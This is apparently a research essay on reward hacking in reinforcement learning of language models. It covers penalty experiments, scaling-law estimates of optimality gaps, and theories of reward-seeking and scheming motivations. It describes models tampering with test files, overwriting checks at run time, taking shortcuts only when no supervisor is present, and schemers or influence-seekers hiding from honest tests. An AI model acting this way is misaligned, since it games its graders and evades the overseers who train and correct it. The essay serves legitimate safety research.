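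A tampering rate below 20% is still some way above zero. Tampering earned 1 − p, where p is the penalty, so a planner would tamper whenever its chance of solving the puzzle honestly was below 1 − p. That threshold is 75% for the smallest penalty and 25% for the largest. A planner would tamper less under larger penalties but never stop entirely, as the model did. A policy that had unlearned most of its tampering could produce the same totals. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing tampering rates on easy and hard puzzles.

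Khalifa and colleagues also tried telling the model not to tamper. A strict instruction quickly suppressed tampering, but the true success rate fell to zero, which the tampering rate alone would not have shown. A milder instruction left the true success rate near 40%.

The best result came from removing the tampering examples, fewer than 200 in all, before fine-tuning. A model trained with those examples nearly always tampered. After their removal, tampering stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition. The reward in this run did not penalise tampering, which still earned a full point on puzzles the model could not solve. The optimal policy for that reward would have tampered on those puzzles, but training did not produce that policy in up to about 160,000 rollouts.

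The examples also affected which exploit the model learned. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model nearly always rewrote the test file. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach, and never edited the test file.

### Penalties that follow the policy

The study by Baldo and colleagues from October 2026 comes closer to the repeated patching that Yudkowsky described. Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties during training on the basis of 32 sampled rollouts at a time. Each reply earns

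r = r_RM − 0.5 · (number of listed habits in the reply)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. The method drops a penalty from the list once no rollout triggers it.

New habits kept appearing throughout the 200 steps. In clinical counselling, the method added 11 penalties in the first 100 steps and 9 in the second 100. In creative writing, it added 11 and then 4. Some of the new habits look like close variants of earlier ones. For example, five of the 20 counselling penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or how a technique works. A separate check was supposed to reject any new penalty that merely reworded an old one, so the policy may have moved, as a planner would, from one form of lecturing to another that the list did not yet cover.

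Adding a new penalty after an earlier one does not prove that the policy replaced one habit with another. The method could add only one penalty at a time and checked only a small sample of replies, so it may have detected existing habits late. Most of the habits also arose without any penalties. Baldo and colleagues checked replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone against the full counselling list. More than 90% of them showed at least one habit. The average reply showed over four, almost three times as many as at the start of training, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Penalties cannot explain the increase in a policy trained without them, and the reward model evidently favoured these habits from the beginning.

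The reward model's own scores suggest that the policy did not fully replace the reward it lost. Late in training, they averaged 0.92 with penalties and 1.00 without them in counselling, and 10.93 with penalties and 12.19 without them in creative writing. If the policy had found an equally rewarding substitute for every penalised habit, the scores should have matched. The policy trained with penalties also gave better counselling on a separate benchmark, scoring 3.84 compared with 3.39 on a 1 to 6 scale. Together these figures suggest partial extinction, with habits outside the list still growing.

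In creative writing, the method penalised excessive length at step 25, later dropped the penalty because the sampled stories no longer triggered it, and had to restore it at step 45 when the habit came back. The habit had only become rare enough to go unnoticed, and designers who stop penalising an exploit once it disappears from their samples also risk its return.

The researchers retrained the reward model to prefer replies without the listed habits, most of which made replies longer. New habits then appeared, including ending a conversation with a bare fragment such as "Night." This is the best candidate for a true substitute, but it looks like an overcorrection, since a one-word reply can hardly contain any padding. Some of the old habits survived the retraining, including asking several questions at once.

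The models also kept finding new loopholes in Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations, where they could read each patch. But they reached most of their highest scores early, so the later loopholes did little to raise their reward further, perhaps because each patch removed an old source of reward. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches addressed a plan's visible wording but left the underlying mechanism open.

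### Policies that stay with their first exploit

A policy penalised for an exploit has to abandon it before it can adopt another strategy. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether standard training techniques help a policy do this. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games for studying unsafe behaviour, into text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the games. Each game has an observed reward, which training uses, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

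In Boat Race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction around a track. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points of observed reward this way, while their hidden reward stayed near zero. Çağatan and Zhao report that training never sampled a policy that completed laps. They attribute this to the models' early competence, which led them to find a rewarding routine at once and stop exploring.

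However, the exploit was probably not the better strategy. A much larger model, which completed laps without training on the game, earned about 24 points of observed reward and 48 of hidden reward. If laps and the exploit yield about the same reward, a planner has no reason to prefer the exploit, and the trained models used it only because they found it first.

Absent Supervisor penalises a shortcut only in episodes with a supervisor present, while the hidden reward penalises it in every episode. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40, roughly the maximum Çağatan and Zhao think possible, and a hidden reward of about 25. They again describe this as a failure to explore. But the best policy for the observed reward takes the shortcut whenever no penalty applies, so more exploration would do little to discourage it. The model kept taking the shortcut under a penalty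 that covered only some episodes, as a planner would.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies:

- Comparing individual actions taken from the same position, in place of whole rollouts, made no difference.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps, up from two, did not help it break out of the pattern.
- A small entropy bonus had no visible effect, and one ten times larger made the outputs incoherent.

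Larger models did not reliably do better either. In a third game, most of the models learned to walk into the water, because this ended the episode and avoided the penalty for further steps. Only one of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal instead, earning nearly the maximum reward.

These experiments show how firmly a policy can settle on its first rewarding strategy. None of the runs then penalised that strategy in every episode, so they do not show how the policy would respond.

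### Comparing the studies

| Study | What the designers penalised or blocked | Known alternative left open | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | One loophole in all its forms | None | Extinction with accurate labels, persistence in one run with noisy ones |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Both ways of tampering | None, but tampering still paid more than failure | Tampering below 20% |
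| Baldo and colleagues | Habits, as they appeared | Other habits that the reward model favoured | Listed habits became rarer, and new ones kept appearing |
| Çağatan and Zhao | A shortcut, in some episodes | The same shortcut in the other episodes | Persistence |
| Liu and colleagues | Loopholes, through written rules | Other loopholes | Substitution |
| *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* | The detectable variants of an exploit | One undetectable variant | A switch to that variant |

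The policy generally used a rewarding alternative when designers left one that was easy to find, and mostly did the task as intended when they closed every exploit they knew of. A planner would do the same in both cases. A planner and a trained policy should differ most when a known alternative is left open but the policy would rarely sample it, and none of the studies tested this case.

### The missing experiment

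A decisive test would put several known exploits into one environment, penalise them one at a time, and continue training long enough for another exploit to replace each penalised one. Existing environments have most of what this requires. *SimHack* (2026) built two environments from the same pool of LeetCode problems, each with a different loophole, and researchers could combine the two. Before training, it drew up to 1,024 samples per problem to measure how often the model already hacked. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used a coding environment with several exploits and a control version in which all of them were patched. However, its tests were deliberately wrong, so correct code could not pass them, and a test of substitution needs tasks on which honest work can also succeed.

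Researchers could run a first version with little compute on the puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, penalising edits to the test file but not changes to the puzzle's target. With random sampling, the cheating 7-billion-parameter model changed the target in about one rollout in 3,000, although that estimate must rest on very few cases. At that rate, a run of 160,000 rollouts would include about 50 such changes. The original experiments each took less than 60 hours on two graphics processors.

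A larger version of the experiment should use exploits for which the competing predictions differ. Suppose the policy has learned to edit the test file, and three other exploits remain. One is a close variant, another is unrelated but common in the base policy, and the last is rare but earns slightly more reward than the others. A planner that compares all three would switch to the rare one. Plain policy gradient training would more likely move the policy to the common one. If the penalty also suppresses similar strategies, the close variant should appear later than its starting rate would suggest. Once the policy settles on a substitute, the researchers would penalise that too, and repeat the process.

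The penalty has to leave a detected exploit with less reward than a failed attempt. The detector should evaluate outcomes, as the accurate monitor did for Qwen3-4B, and a separate check should count every exploit, penalised or not.

The experiment also needs a run without penalties, because Baldo and colleagues' results show that a second exploit may become more common even when the first is not penalised. In another control, the researchers would patch every exploit except the penalised one to see how much honest performance recovers when no substitute exists. Reversing the order of the penalties would show whether the policy's later strategies depend on what it learned first.

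Rarer exploits need longer runs. The Qwen3-4B runs took about three hours for 200 steps on four H200 processors. If take-off time is again inversely proportional to the starting rate, an exploit with a starting rate of one in 10,000 would need roughly 700 to 900 steps, or about half a day. An exploit as rare as Y would need more than 70,000 steps, or about seven weeks.

Researchers would also have to repeat each condition more often than usual. If no substitute appears in three runs, the true chance of one appearing in any given run could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If none appears in ten runs, the upper limit would be 26%.

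## How far large training runs are from the limit

The penalty experiments used small models and short runs, while step 4 of the convergence argument concerns large training runs. Whether large runs approach the limit depends on why a trained policy falls short of the optimum. Training longer with the same recipe would remove only part of the shortfall, because the reward under a given recipe can level off below the optimum.

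Write R(C) for the average reward after an amount of compute C, A for the plateau at which it levels off, and J* for the reward of the optimal policy. The optimality gap is then

J* − R(C) = (A − R(C)) + (J* − A)

More compute shrinks the first part. To shrink the second, developers have to change the recipe, meaning the algorithm, its settings or the model.

### How fast the first part shrinks

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a formula for R(C), and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on experiments with it:

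R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the reward before training, C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Subtracting both sides from A gives the first part of the gap:

A − R(C) = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C/C_mid)^B)

With B = 1, the first part is half of A − R₀ when C equals C_mid, 1/11 of it at ten times that compute, and 1/101 at a hundred times. The second part, J* − A, does not depend on C.

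Suppose the coding agent's honest work improves during training from a reward of 0.40 to a plateau of 0.60, while the unrelated exploit Y would earn 0.97. With B = 1, the gap develops as follows:

| Compute | Average reward | First part, A − R(C) | Second part, J* − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.37 |
| 10 × C_mid | 0.582 | 0.018 | 0.37 |
| 100 × C_mid | 0.598 | 0.002 | 0.37 |

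The agent gets steadily closer to its plateau, but it comes no closer to using Y.

Khatri and colleagues mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps they measured its success rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. Their largest run lasted 7,400 steps and used 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. The fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid ≈ 10,900 GPU-hours.

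According to this curve, 2.3% of the gain from R₀ to A remained at the end of the run, which is at most 1.5 percentage points of success rate. The second part of the gap could be as large as 35.5 points if some setting of the same network's weights could solve every problem. It is probably smaller, because a model of this size may be unable to solve some problems within the length limit.

Comparing two recipes gives a lower bound, for one of them, on the part of the gap that more compute does not close. With a smaller batch, the model had a fitted plateau of 0.610. With a larger batch, the same model can reach about 0.645, so the smaller-batch recipe levels off at least 3.5 points below the best the network can do. Extrapolated to 100,000 GPU-hours, the smaller-batch recipe's fitted curve is less than a tenth of a point below its plateau, so further compute would close almost none of its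 remaining gap.

There is good evidence that a large run can come very close to the limit of its particular training recipe. But step 4 requires the run to approach the optimal policy for the penalised reward, which may not be the same as that limit.

### What raises the plateau

Several changes to the recipe moved A by more than 0.02, the margin of error that Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs:

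| Change | Plateau before | Plateau after |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision, in an early recipe | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Raising the limit on response length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Using a larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.610 | 0.710 |

The precision fix mattered because one program generated the rollouts and another computed the updates, and small numerical differences between them distorted the training signal. The form of the loss also had a large effect, with two newer losses, CISPO and GSPO, reaching much higher plateaus than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. As the researchers relaxed DAPO's clipping threshold, its plateau first rose and then fell.

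Other choices, such as how to normalise advantages and whether to penalise long answers, mainly changed how quickly training reached the plateau. For a fixed batch size, using fewer problems with more attempts at each also made little difference.

The effects of individual design choices on the plateau, A, are not additive. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. A stayed within the margin of error each time. Even the precision fix, which had raised A by 0.09 in the early recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the final recipe. A therefore depends on the whole recipe, and a developer cannot work it out from a list of components.

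Some recipes break down before they reach a plateau, and after that more compute widens the optimality gap. The researchers' version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more responses hit the length limit and performance fell.

None of these experiments included a known exploit or a penalty, so they do not show whether a higher plateau would bring a policy closer to using an exploit. Two parts of ScaleRL might have that effect. It drops problems that the policy already solves at least 90% of the time, and it ignores groups in which every attempt earned the same reward. In a coding environment, this would remove many tasks that the policy already solves honestly and leave more of the batch for harder ones, where a successful exploit receives its largest advantage.

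If developers improve the recipe as well as adding compute with each new generation of models, policies may move closer to the optimum than extra compute alone would bring them.

### How far to trust a fitted plateau

The sizes of the gap's two parts are only as reliable as the estimate of A. For the 100,000 GPU-hour run, Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law, the usual formula for pretraining. Fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted an eventual success rate of 100%. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the prediction fell to 74%. The sigmoid formula gave 64.5% in both cases, and the actual curve flattened near 65%. Someone relying on the first power-law fit would have concluded that more compute could close the entire gap.

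Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a simpler log-linear law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin · log(C/C_ref)

where B_lin is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of two Qwen3-14B runs, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Within the first 200 steps the two laws were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond that point, the run trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear law more closely. The run trained on mathematics and code began to level off, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores.

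Predictions at about twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and for the average over five benchmarks. They were less reliable for coding and planning, where the curves also fitted the early data less well. The sigmoid explained 94 to 99% of the variation in scores on the mathematics benchmarks, but 87 to 88% on the coding benchmark and 86 to 93% on the planning benchmark. The tasks in the convergence argument are mostly coding tasks, so extrapolating far is riskier for them.

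The plateaus were even less certain. For the mathematics-and-code run, fits to the same coding-benchmark scores gave a plateau of 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours but 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. For the mathematics-only run, the fitted plateau on that benchmark was 100%, the highest value the procedure allowed, with a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues warn that these values do not establish a long-run ceiling.

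Their theory explains why a curve can fit well even if it doesn't identify the limit. They analyse a policy that trains on a single problem and becomes steadily more likely to choose a valid strategy. Over a limited range of training, the sigmoid and log-linear laws both approximate its reward, with an error that shrinks with the square of the range's width. In one example, the probability of a valid strategy rises from 65% to 95%, and the error is at most about 5 percentage points for the sigmoid and 2 for the log-linear law. But even in this simplified model, the fitted A need not equal the reward the policy eventually approaches.

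### Agentic tasks and disclosed compute

Khatri and colleagues leave agentic tasks to future work. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, have since fitted scaling laws for agents with 4 to 14 billion parameters, but they vary the data instead of total compute. They measure loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate on tasks outside the training set. For each kind of data they fit

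L = K · D^(−α) + L_∞

where D is the amount of data, K is a constant and L_∞ is the loss that remains however much of that data they add. For software engineering with Qwen3-8B, α was 0.39 for new environments, 0.24 for new tasks and 0.10 for extra rollouts on the same tasks. Ten times as much data would therefore remove about 59% of the reducible loss if it consisted of environments, 42% if it consisted of tasks, and only 21% if it consisted of rollouts.

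The convergence theorems describe a policy that keeps training on a fixed distribution of tasks. Extra rollouts match this most closely, and they brought the smallest improvement. New tasks and environments helped more, but they also change the objective, so the policy moves towards a different optimum. However, these laws measure success on new tasks. A policy could approach the optimum on its training tasks, perhaps by exploiting quirks in their tests, without improving elsewhere.

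Total compute alone is also a poor measure of how far a run has progressed. Two of the Qwen3-8B runs used the same number of rollout tokens and the same compute for updates, but their success rates differed by 14 points because He and colleagues had divided the data differently.

Much less has been published about the largest models. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. Outsiders do not know C_mid, B or A for any of these models. If the earlier run had stopped at C_mid and B were 1, a tenfold increase would cut the first part of the gap from a half to an eleventh of A − R₀.

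Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps, as Cheng and colleagues note. A curve that is still rising like this doesn't show where it will level off, so no one could use it to split the gap into its two parts.

### What long tasks change

Agents increasingly work on tasks that take hundreds of steps, and longer tasks mean fewer rollouts for the same compute. The largest mathematics run sampled about 15 million rollouts, if its batch of 2,048 counts rollouts as the smaller batch of 768 does. An exploit as rare as Y, at one in a million, would have appeared about 15 times. If each rollout were a hundred times as long, the same number of tokens would cover only 150,000 rollouts, and the run would probably end without producing Y.

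Reward also becomes sparser. A pass-or-fail test gives one result whether the rollout contains ten commands or a thousand. If every step has to go right, success becomes less frequent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts, but a 500-step task in 0.7%. At that rate, 90% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success and provide no learning signal.

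Finally, it becomes harder to determine which actions earned the reward, a problem known as credit assignment. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the effect of one good decision is mixed with noise from all the others. Suppose a task contains ten choices, each of which raises the chance of passing from 45% to 55%. If the policy makes each choice half the time, it takes about 400 rollouts to estimate the effect of one choice with a standard error half the size of that effect. With 100 choices that each have a tenth of the effect, it takes about 40,000.

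These difficulties slow honest work and exploits to different degrees. An exploit of five commands is still five commands long when the task grows from 100 steps to 500. At 99% reliability per command, it still works 95% of the time. It also has a large effect on the reward, so the algorithm needs few examples to detect it. Longer tasks can therefore leave training further from the limit overall while making a short exploit easier to learn relative to honest work, provided the policy samples the exploit at all.

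Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding intermediate progress. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewards with at least three checkable signals per rollout had the same effect as 1.4 to 2.1 times as many rollouts with a reward only at the end. This gain is modest compared with a hundredfold increase in length, and an agent might also learn to exploit each intermediate check.

Length may delay learning without changing the shape of the curve. When Khatri and colleagues raised the response limit to 32,000 tokens, C_mid rose from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, while B hardly changed. That experiment allowed longer responses to the same problems and did not test longer tasks. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a similar result for tasks that do differ in length. Hilton and colleagues found in 2023 that a longer horizon changed the coefficient of the compute-optimal scaling relationship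 but not its exponent. If that also holds for language-model agents, longer tasks would multiply the compute needed without changing the trend.

### A growing exploit under a flat average

A reward curve can level off while an exploit is still becoming more common, because a rare strategy contributes almost nothing to the average. If the agent uses Y with probability y and otherwise works honestly, its average reward is

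0.60 + 0.37y

y has to reach 5.4% to move this average by 0.02, the margin of error for A in the mathematics experiments. An exploit that started at one in a million could become 54,000 times more common before it moved the average that much. Even 16,000 test attempts, the number Khatri and colleagues made at each check, would probably not include an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 attempts.

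A sigmoid fitted to the flat stretch would put A at 0.60, although the optimum is 0.97. It would also not show how abrupt the later rise can be. Under the formula, the log-odds of the fraction of the total gain achieved so far grow by B each time compute increases by a factor of e (about 2.7). With B = 2, 4% more compute raises these log-odds by less than 0.1, but in the earlier two-strategy example, the log-odds of Y rose by about 17 during the last 4% of the run.

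A run may plateau even when there is no exploit left to find. The fitted curve predicted the second half of the 100,000 GPU-hour run, so no new strategy became dominant during that time. Mathematics problems with checked answers may also have few exploits worth finding.

Real training has lowered a model's average success rate while increasing the number of problems it could sometimes solve. After Cheng and colleagues trained a Gemma model on mathematics, its success rate on a planning benchmark fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but the number of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 16 to 30. The model gave 2,819 fewer correct answers on the original 16 problems and 1,011 more on the 14 new ones. These were correct solutions, but an exploit that worked on only a few tasks could spread in the same way while the average fell.

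In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) observed one behaviour displacing another in the computer game Craftax. Their agents first learned to defeat enemies for reward. As they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more, they stopped fighting, even though fighting was still rewarded. The researchers think this explains why, over one range of compute, a smaller model overtook a larger one before falling behind again, because an agent replacing one skill with another needs less capacity than one adding a skill.

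The average return in Craftax was also a poor basis for prediction. Zheng and colleagues had more success with Elo scores, which rank agents by how often each earns a higher return than another on the same game instance. A law fitted to these scores predicted performance at a hundred times the compute, with an error of about 11 percentage points in the win rate. But Elo scores only compare agents with one another, so they don't measure how far the latest agent is from the optimal policy, even if it beats all earlier ones.

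### Whether there is a limit to approach

Some critics of the convergence argument doubt that the limit is meaningful in an open-ended world. Infinite training requires a data distribution, so someone has to decide how often each task occurs. The result may also depend on whether the amount of data or the training time goes to infinity first. A capable agent might also interfere with its own training. For example, setting its learning rate to zero would break the assumptions behind theorems about both finite and infinite training.

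The first of these objections can be answered for much of today's training. Khatri and colleagues made repeated passes over a fixed set of about 52,000 problems, with a fixed reward and a maximum response length. The number of possible responses was therefore finite, so an optimal policy exists and the gap to it is well defined. The objection is stronger when developers keep adding environments or revising the reward, and strongest for an agent that learns while deployed and can influence what it learns from.

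Defenders can reply that the argument requires only that more training make a policy better at collecting reward, which can happen even if the policy never reaches an optimum or has no fixed one. Developers use reinforcement learning because it reliably moves agents towards rewarded outcomes. One critic accepts that trained agents often reach those outcomes, but says this describes their behaviour in training and is no evidence about what they will do elsewhere.

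The reply works for average reward, which does rise with compute under a stable recipe. But the convergence argument depends on a different trend, in which the policy uses the best remaining exploit more and more. An agent can earn more reward by getting better at honest work, as in the example where its reward rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The probability of an exploit can also fall for a long time before it rises, as the probability of X′ did in the four-strategy example. A rising reward curve is therefore compatible with both substitution and extinction.

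Some argue that developers who stop a run when a second measure looks best are in effect training on both measures. Others reply that this choice supplies very little selection. Picking the best of 12 runs provides at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, whereas turning a one-in-a-million strategy into a certainty takes about 20 bits, so the gradient updates would have to supply most of the selection. The stopping point can still decide the result when a strategy becomes common as suddenly as Y did in the two-strategy example.

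### Measuring the gap to a known exploit

Researchers usually cannot calculate J* for a realistic environment, but they can build in an exploit and measure the reward it yields. If the network can learn to use the exploit reliably, the optimal policy must get at least that much reward. The exploit's reward minus the trained policy's reward is then a lower bound on the optimality gap.

We can make a rough estimate of this kind from two of the earlier experiments. On the test problems, Qwen3-4B trained without a countermeasure missed at most about 7% of the reward for passing. In the puzzle experiment of Khalifa and colleagues, the shortfall was at most 4 percentage points for the model that had seen examples of tampering. It was about 22 points for the model that had not, because that model hardly ever tampered with the puzzles it failed to solve.

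Small runs can thus come close to the best known exploit when the policy already uses it often enough, but remain far from it otherwise. More training might have closed part of the 22-point gap by improving the honest model. To find out, researchers would have to fit a curve to the first half of a longer run, test it on the second half, and compare the estimated plateau with the exploit's reward.

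They could also test the second part of the gap directly by taking a policy that has reached its plateau, teaching a copy to use the exploit from a few examples, and continuing to train both. If the copy settled at a higher reward, that would show that the original plateau was below the optimum and that the network had been capable of doing better.

Researchers should track the probability of an exploit as well as the average reward. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so they can write out an exploit and calculate how likely the policy is to produce those exact commands, even if it would take billions of rollouts to sample them. This underestimates the exploit's total probability, because the policy might carry it out with different commands. But if the logarithm of the calculated probability keeps rising after the reward curve has gone flat, the policy is still moving towards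 the exploit, and researchers can see this long before the exploit appears in their samples.

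## Policies that find substitutes by reasoning

In every calculation so far, a policy adopted a new exploit only after training had raised that exploit's probability. A policy that has learned to reason about how a test or grader scores its work might not need that training. If its usual exploit fails, it could look for another in the same rollout, with its weights unchanged. It would then replace the failed exploit as a planner would, even if its training had stopped far from the convergence limit.

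### A bandit whose arms swap

One example from the dispute over whether trained agents optimise reward uses a two-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. The left arm gives a reward of 1 and the right arm gives 0. A small network with no input and no memory learns by policy gradient to choose left. If the rewards are swapped after training stops, the network keeps choosing left, because nothing it computes depends on the reward.

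Resuming training helps only slowly. If the network still chooses "right" one time in a thousand, the take-off formula gives about 500 updates before "right" becomes its usual choice. Each later swap takes about as many updates, because training first has to undo the preference it produced earlier.

A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. Suppose one is trained on a two-armed bandit whose arms swap payoffs from time to time, and its input includes its past choices and rewards. After a swap, the trained network picks the wrong arm a few times and then abruptly switches to the other, even though its weights are frozen. Training favoured weights that earn reward across many swaps, and the best policy for that task uses past choices and rewards to detect a swap.

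The number of failures it needs depends on how common swaps are. For example, let the good arm pay out 80% of the time and the bad arm 20%, and let the arms swap with a probability of one in a thousand before each choice. A failure is then four times as likely if the network is on the bad arm. After a long run of successes, an ideal observer would reason as follows:

| Failures in a row | Probability that the arms have swapped |
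|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 63% |

It should switch after the fifth failure. If the arms swapped one time in ten, it should switch after the second.

The example shows that a policy can compare strategies or model its environment even if the policy gradient method that trained it does neither. Similarly, evolution produced people who can plan, though it cannot plan itself. So even if reward only shapes a policy from outside, the resulting policy may track reward and adapt when the source of reward changes.

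But the example shows only that this is possible. A simple rule such as "change arms after five failures in a row" would make nearly the same choices with much less computation, and training could equally well produce that rule. The network had also used both arms and met many swaps in training, so it never had to come up with a third arm. The equivalent for a coding agent is switching between exploits that have already earned reward, which even the earlier lookup table could do. To find an exploit that training never rewarded, the agent would have to work out from the code it is given that the exploit will pass the tests. The bandit example does not show how often training produces policies that do this.

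Language models have the necessary memory, and the models in Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations could also read each new rule before losing any reward because of it. The recurrent network could also switch without a single failure if one of its inputs showed which arm gave the reward.

### When training reinforces the search

Reasoning can also make a rare exploit spread much sooner in training. Suppose that 10% of the coding agent's rollouts begin by working out how the checker decides whether the agent has passed, and that this search used to lead to test edits (X). The designers penalise X and mention the penalty in the prompt. If the search now always leads to run-time overwriting (X′), it earns a reward of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for honest work. Training then reinforces the search, which appears in half of all rollouts after about 20 updates with exact gradients. If X′ were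 instead a separate strategy with a starting probability of one in a thousand, it would need about 1,450 updates to become that common.

The penalty has the opposite effect if searches still mostly lead to X. When a share f of searches find X′ and the rest end in X, searching earns 0.95f on average, which beats honest work only if f is above about 63%. Below that, the penalty makes searching rarer, along with the exploits it would have found. Training also shifts the remaining searches from X towards X′, so the outcome depends on which change is faster. The same penalty could therefore lead to extinction in a policy that searches badly and to rapid substitution in one that searches well.

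### Motivations that earn the same reward

Whether a policy searches for a substitute depends on what training has made it pursue, and reward may not determine that. The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris published in December 2025, starts from a causal chain in which an action affects the reward, the reward affects which patterns of reasoning training reinforces, and those patterns influence what the deployed model does. A motivation is fit if it leads to actions that cause training to keep it.

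Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an extension from January 2026, recalls the three main kinds of motivation that could be maximally fit under this model:

- A fitness-seeker pursues its own selection, or something that leads directly to it, such as high reward.
- A schemer pursues a long-term goal of some other kind, and seeks selection because deployment would help it reach that goal.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower drives, such as hard-coding test answers and flattering users, that together earn as much reward.

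Reward-seekers are one kind of fitness-seeker. An influence-seeker, for example, tries to remain the system that does the work in deployment, even if it has to give up reward. Redwood Research also distinguishes policies that pursue the reward for a whole episode from policies that choose each action only for that action's own return. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, both kinds of policy behave identically in training.

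The differences appear in new situations, and the table applies the definitions to two of them. The second is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the model control over its own reward in an isolated setting, although they may later retrain a model that accepts.

| Motivation | The usual exploit stops working | Developers run an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | Tries its other habits | Depends on the habits |
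| Reward-seeker | Looks for any other way to score | Takes the reward |
| Influence-seeker | Looks for another way, unless developers would notice and remove it | Declines, to avoid removal |
| Schemer | The same, while this serves its long-term goal | Declines, for the same reason |

Redwood Research gives reasons to expect a single, general goal. Training reinforces such a goal in every environment, but a narrow habit only where it is useful. A schemer also has to work out that its long-term goal requires being selected. If training never uses that step, the step may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. But training may settle on whatever it reinforced first. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it explores early, and the same applies to the reasoning behind them. This matches the earlier result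 that the more common of two equally rewarded strategies prevails.

Selecting against one motivation could also produce another. If developers train against the reward-seekers that honest tests expose, they may get influence-seekers, or reward-seekers that no longer believe the tests are honest. This resembles the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem, except that developers block a motivation instead of an action. No experiment supports this prediction yet. Redwood Research describes its categories as idealised, expects real motivations to be mixtures, and thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

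### A critical number of environments

The toy model in *Physics of RL*, which favours reasoning about reward when training is varied, sorts rollouts into those that include such reasoning and those that don't. The expected reward in one environment is then

p · s + (1 − p) · l

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking rollout. The reward-seeking skill s is the average reward of those rollouts, and the local skill l is the average reward of the others. Local skill can include memorised exploits as well as honest work, so a low p does not imply an honest agent.

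As in the two-strategy example, reward-seeking spreads as long as s is above l, but only slowly while p is small. Each skill also improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it. At first nearly all rollouts use the local skill, so l rises much faster than s. If l overtakes s before reward-seeking has become common, reward-seeking declines.

Adding environments can change whether reward-seeking or local skills dominate, through transfer between environments. When reasoning about reward succeeds in one environment, it may become more likely in the others. If local skills transfer poorly, adding environments speeds up the growth of reward-seeking but not of local skills. The critical number of environments is the smallest number at which reward-seeking dominates after training.

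A rough calculation could use initial values of s = 0.95 and l = 0.60 and assume that both skills improve equally fast with use, that reward-seeking reasoning transfers completely, and that skills do not transfer at all.

| Starting share of reward-seeking rollouts | Critical number of environments |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 5,000 |

If reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, it needs about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* likewise reports that the critical number of environments plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic axes is nearly a straight line, even in simulations where the environments differ. If only a tenth of the reasoning transferred, the required numbers would also be about ten times larger.

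The prediction depends on which skills transfer between environments. Ordinary programming skill probably transfers well between repositories, and if it transfers much better than reasoning about reward, adding environments could favour programming skill instead. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about arithmetic, which applies to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking.

The model makes several other strong assumptions:

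- Every rollout either seeks reward or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- Both kinds of rollout can eventually earn the maximum reward.
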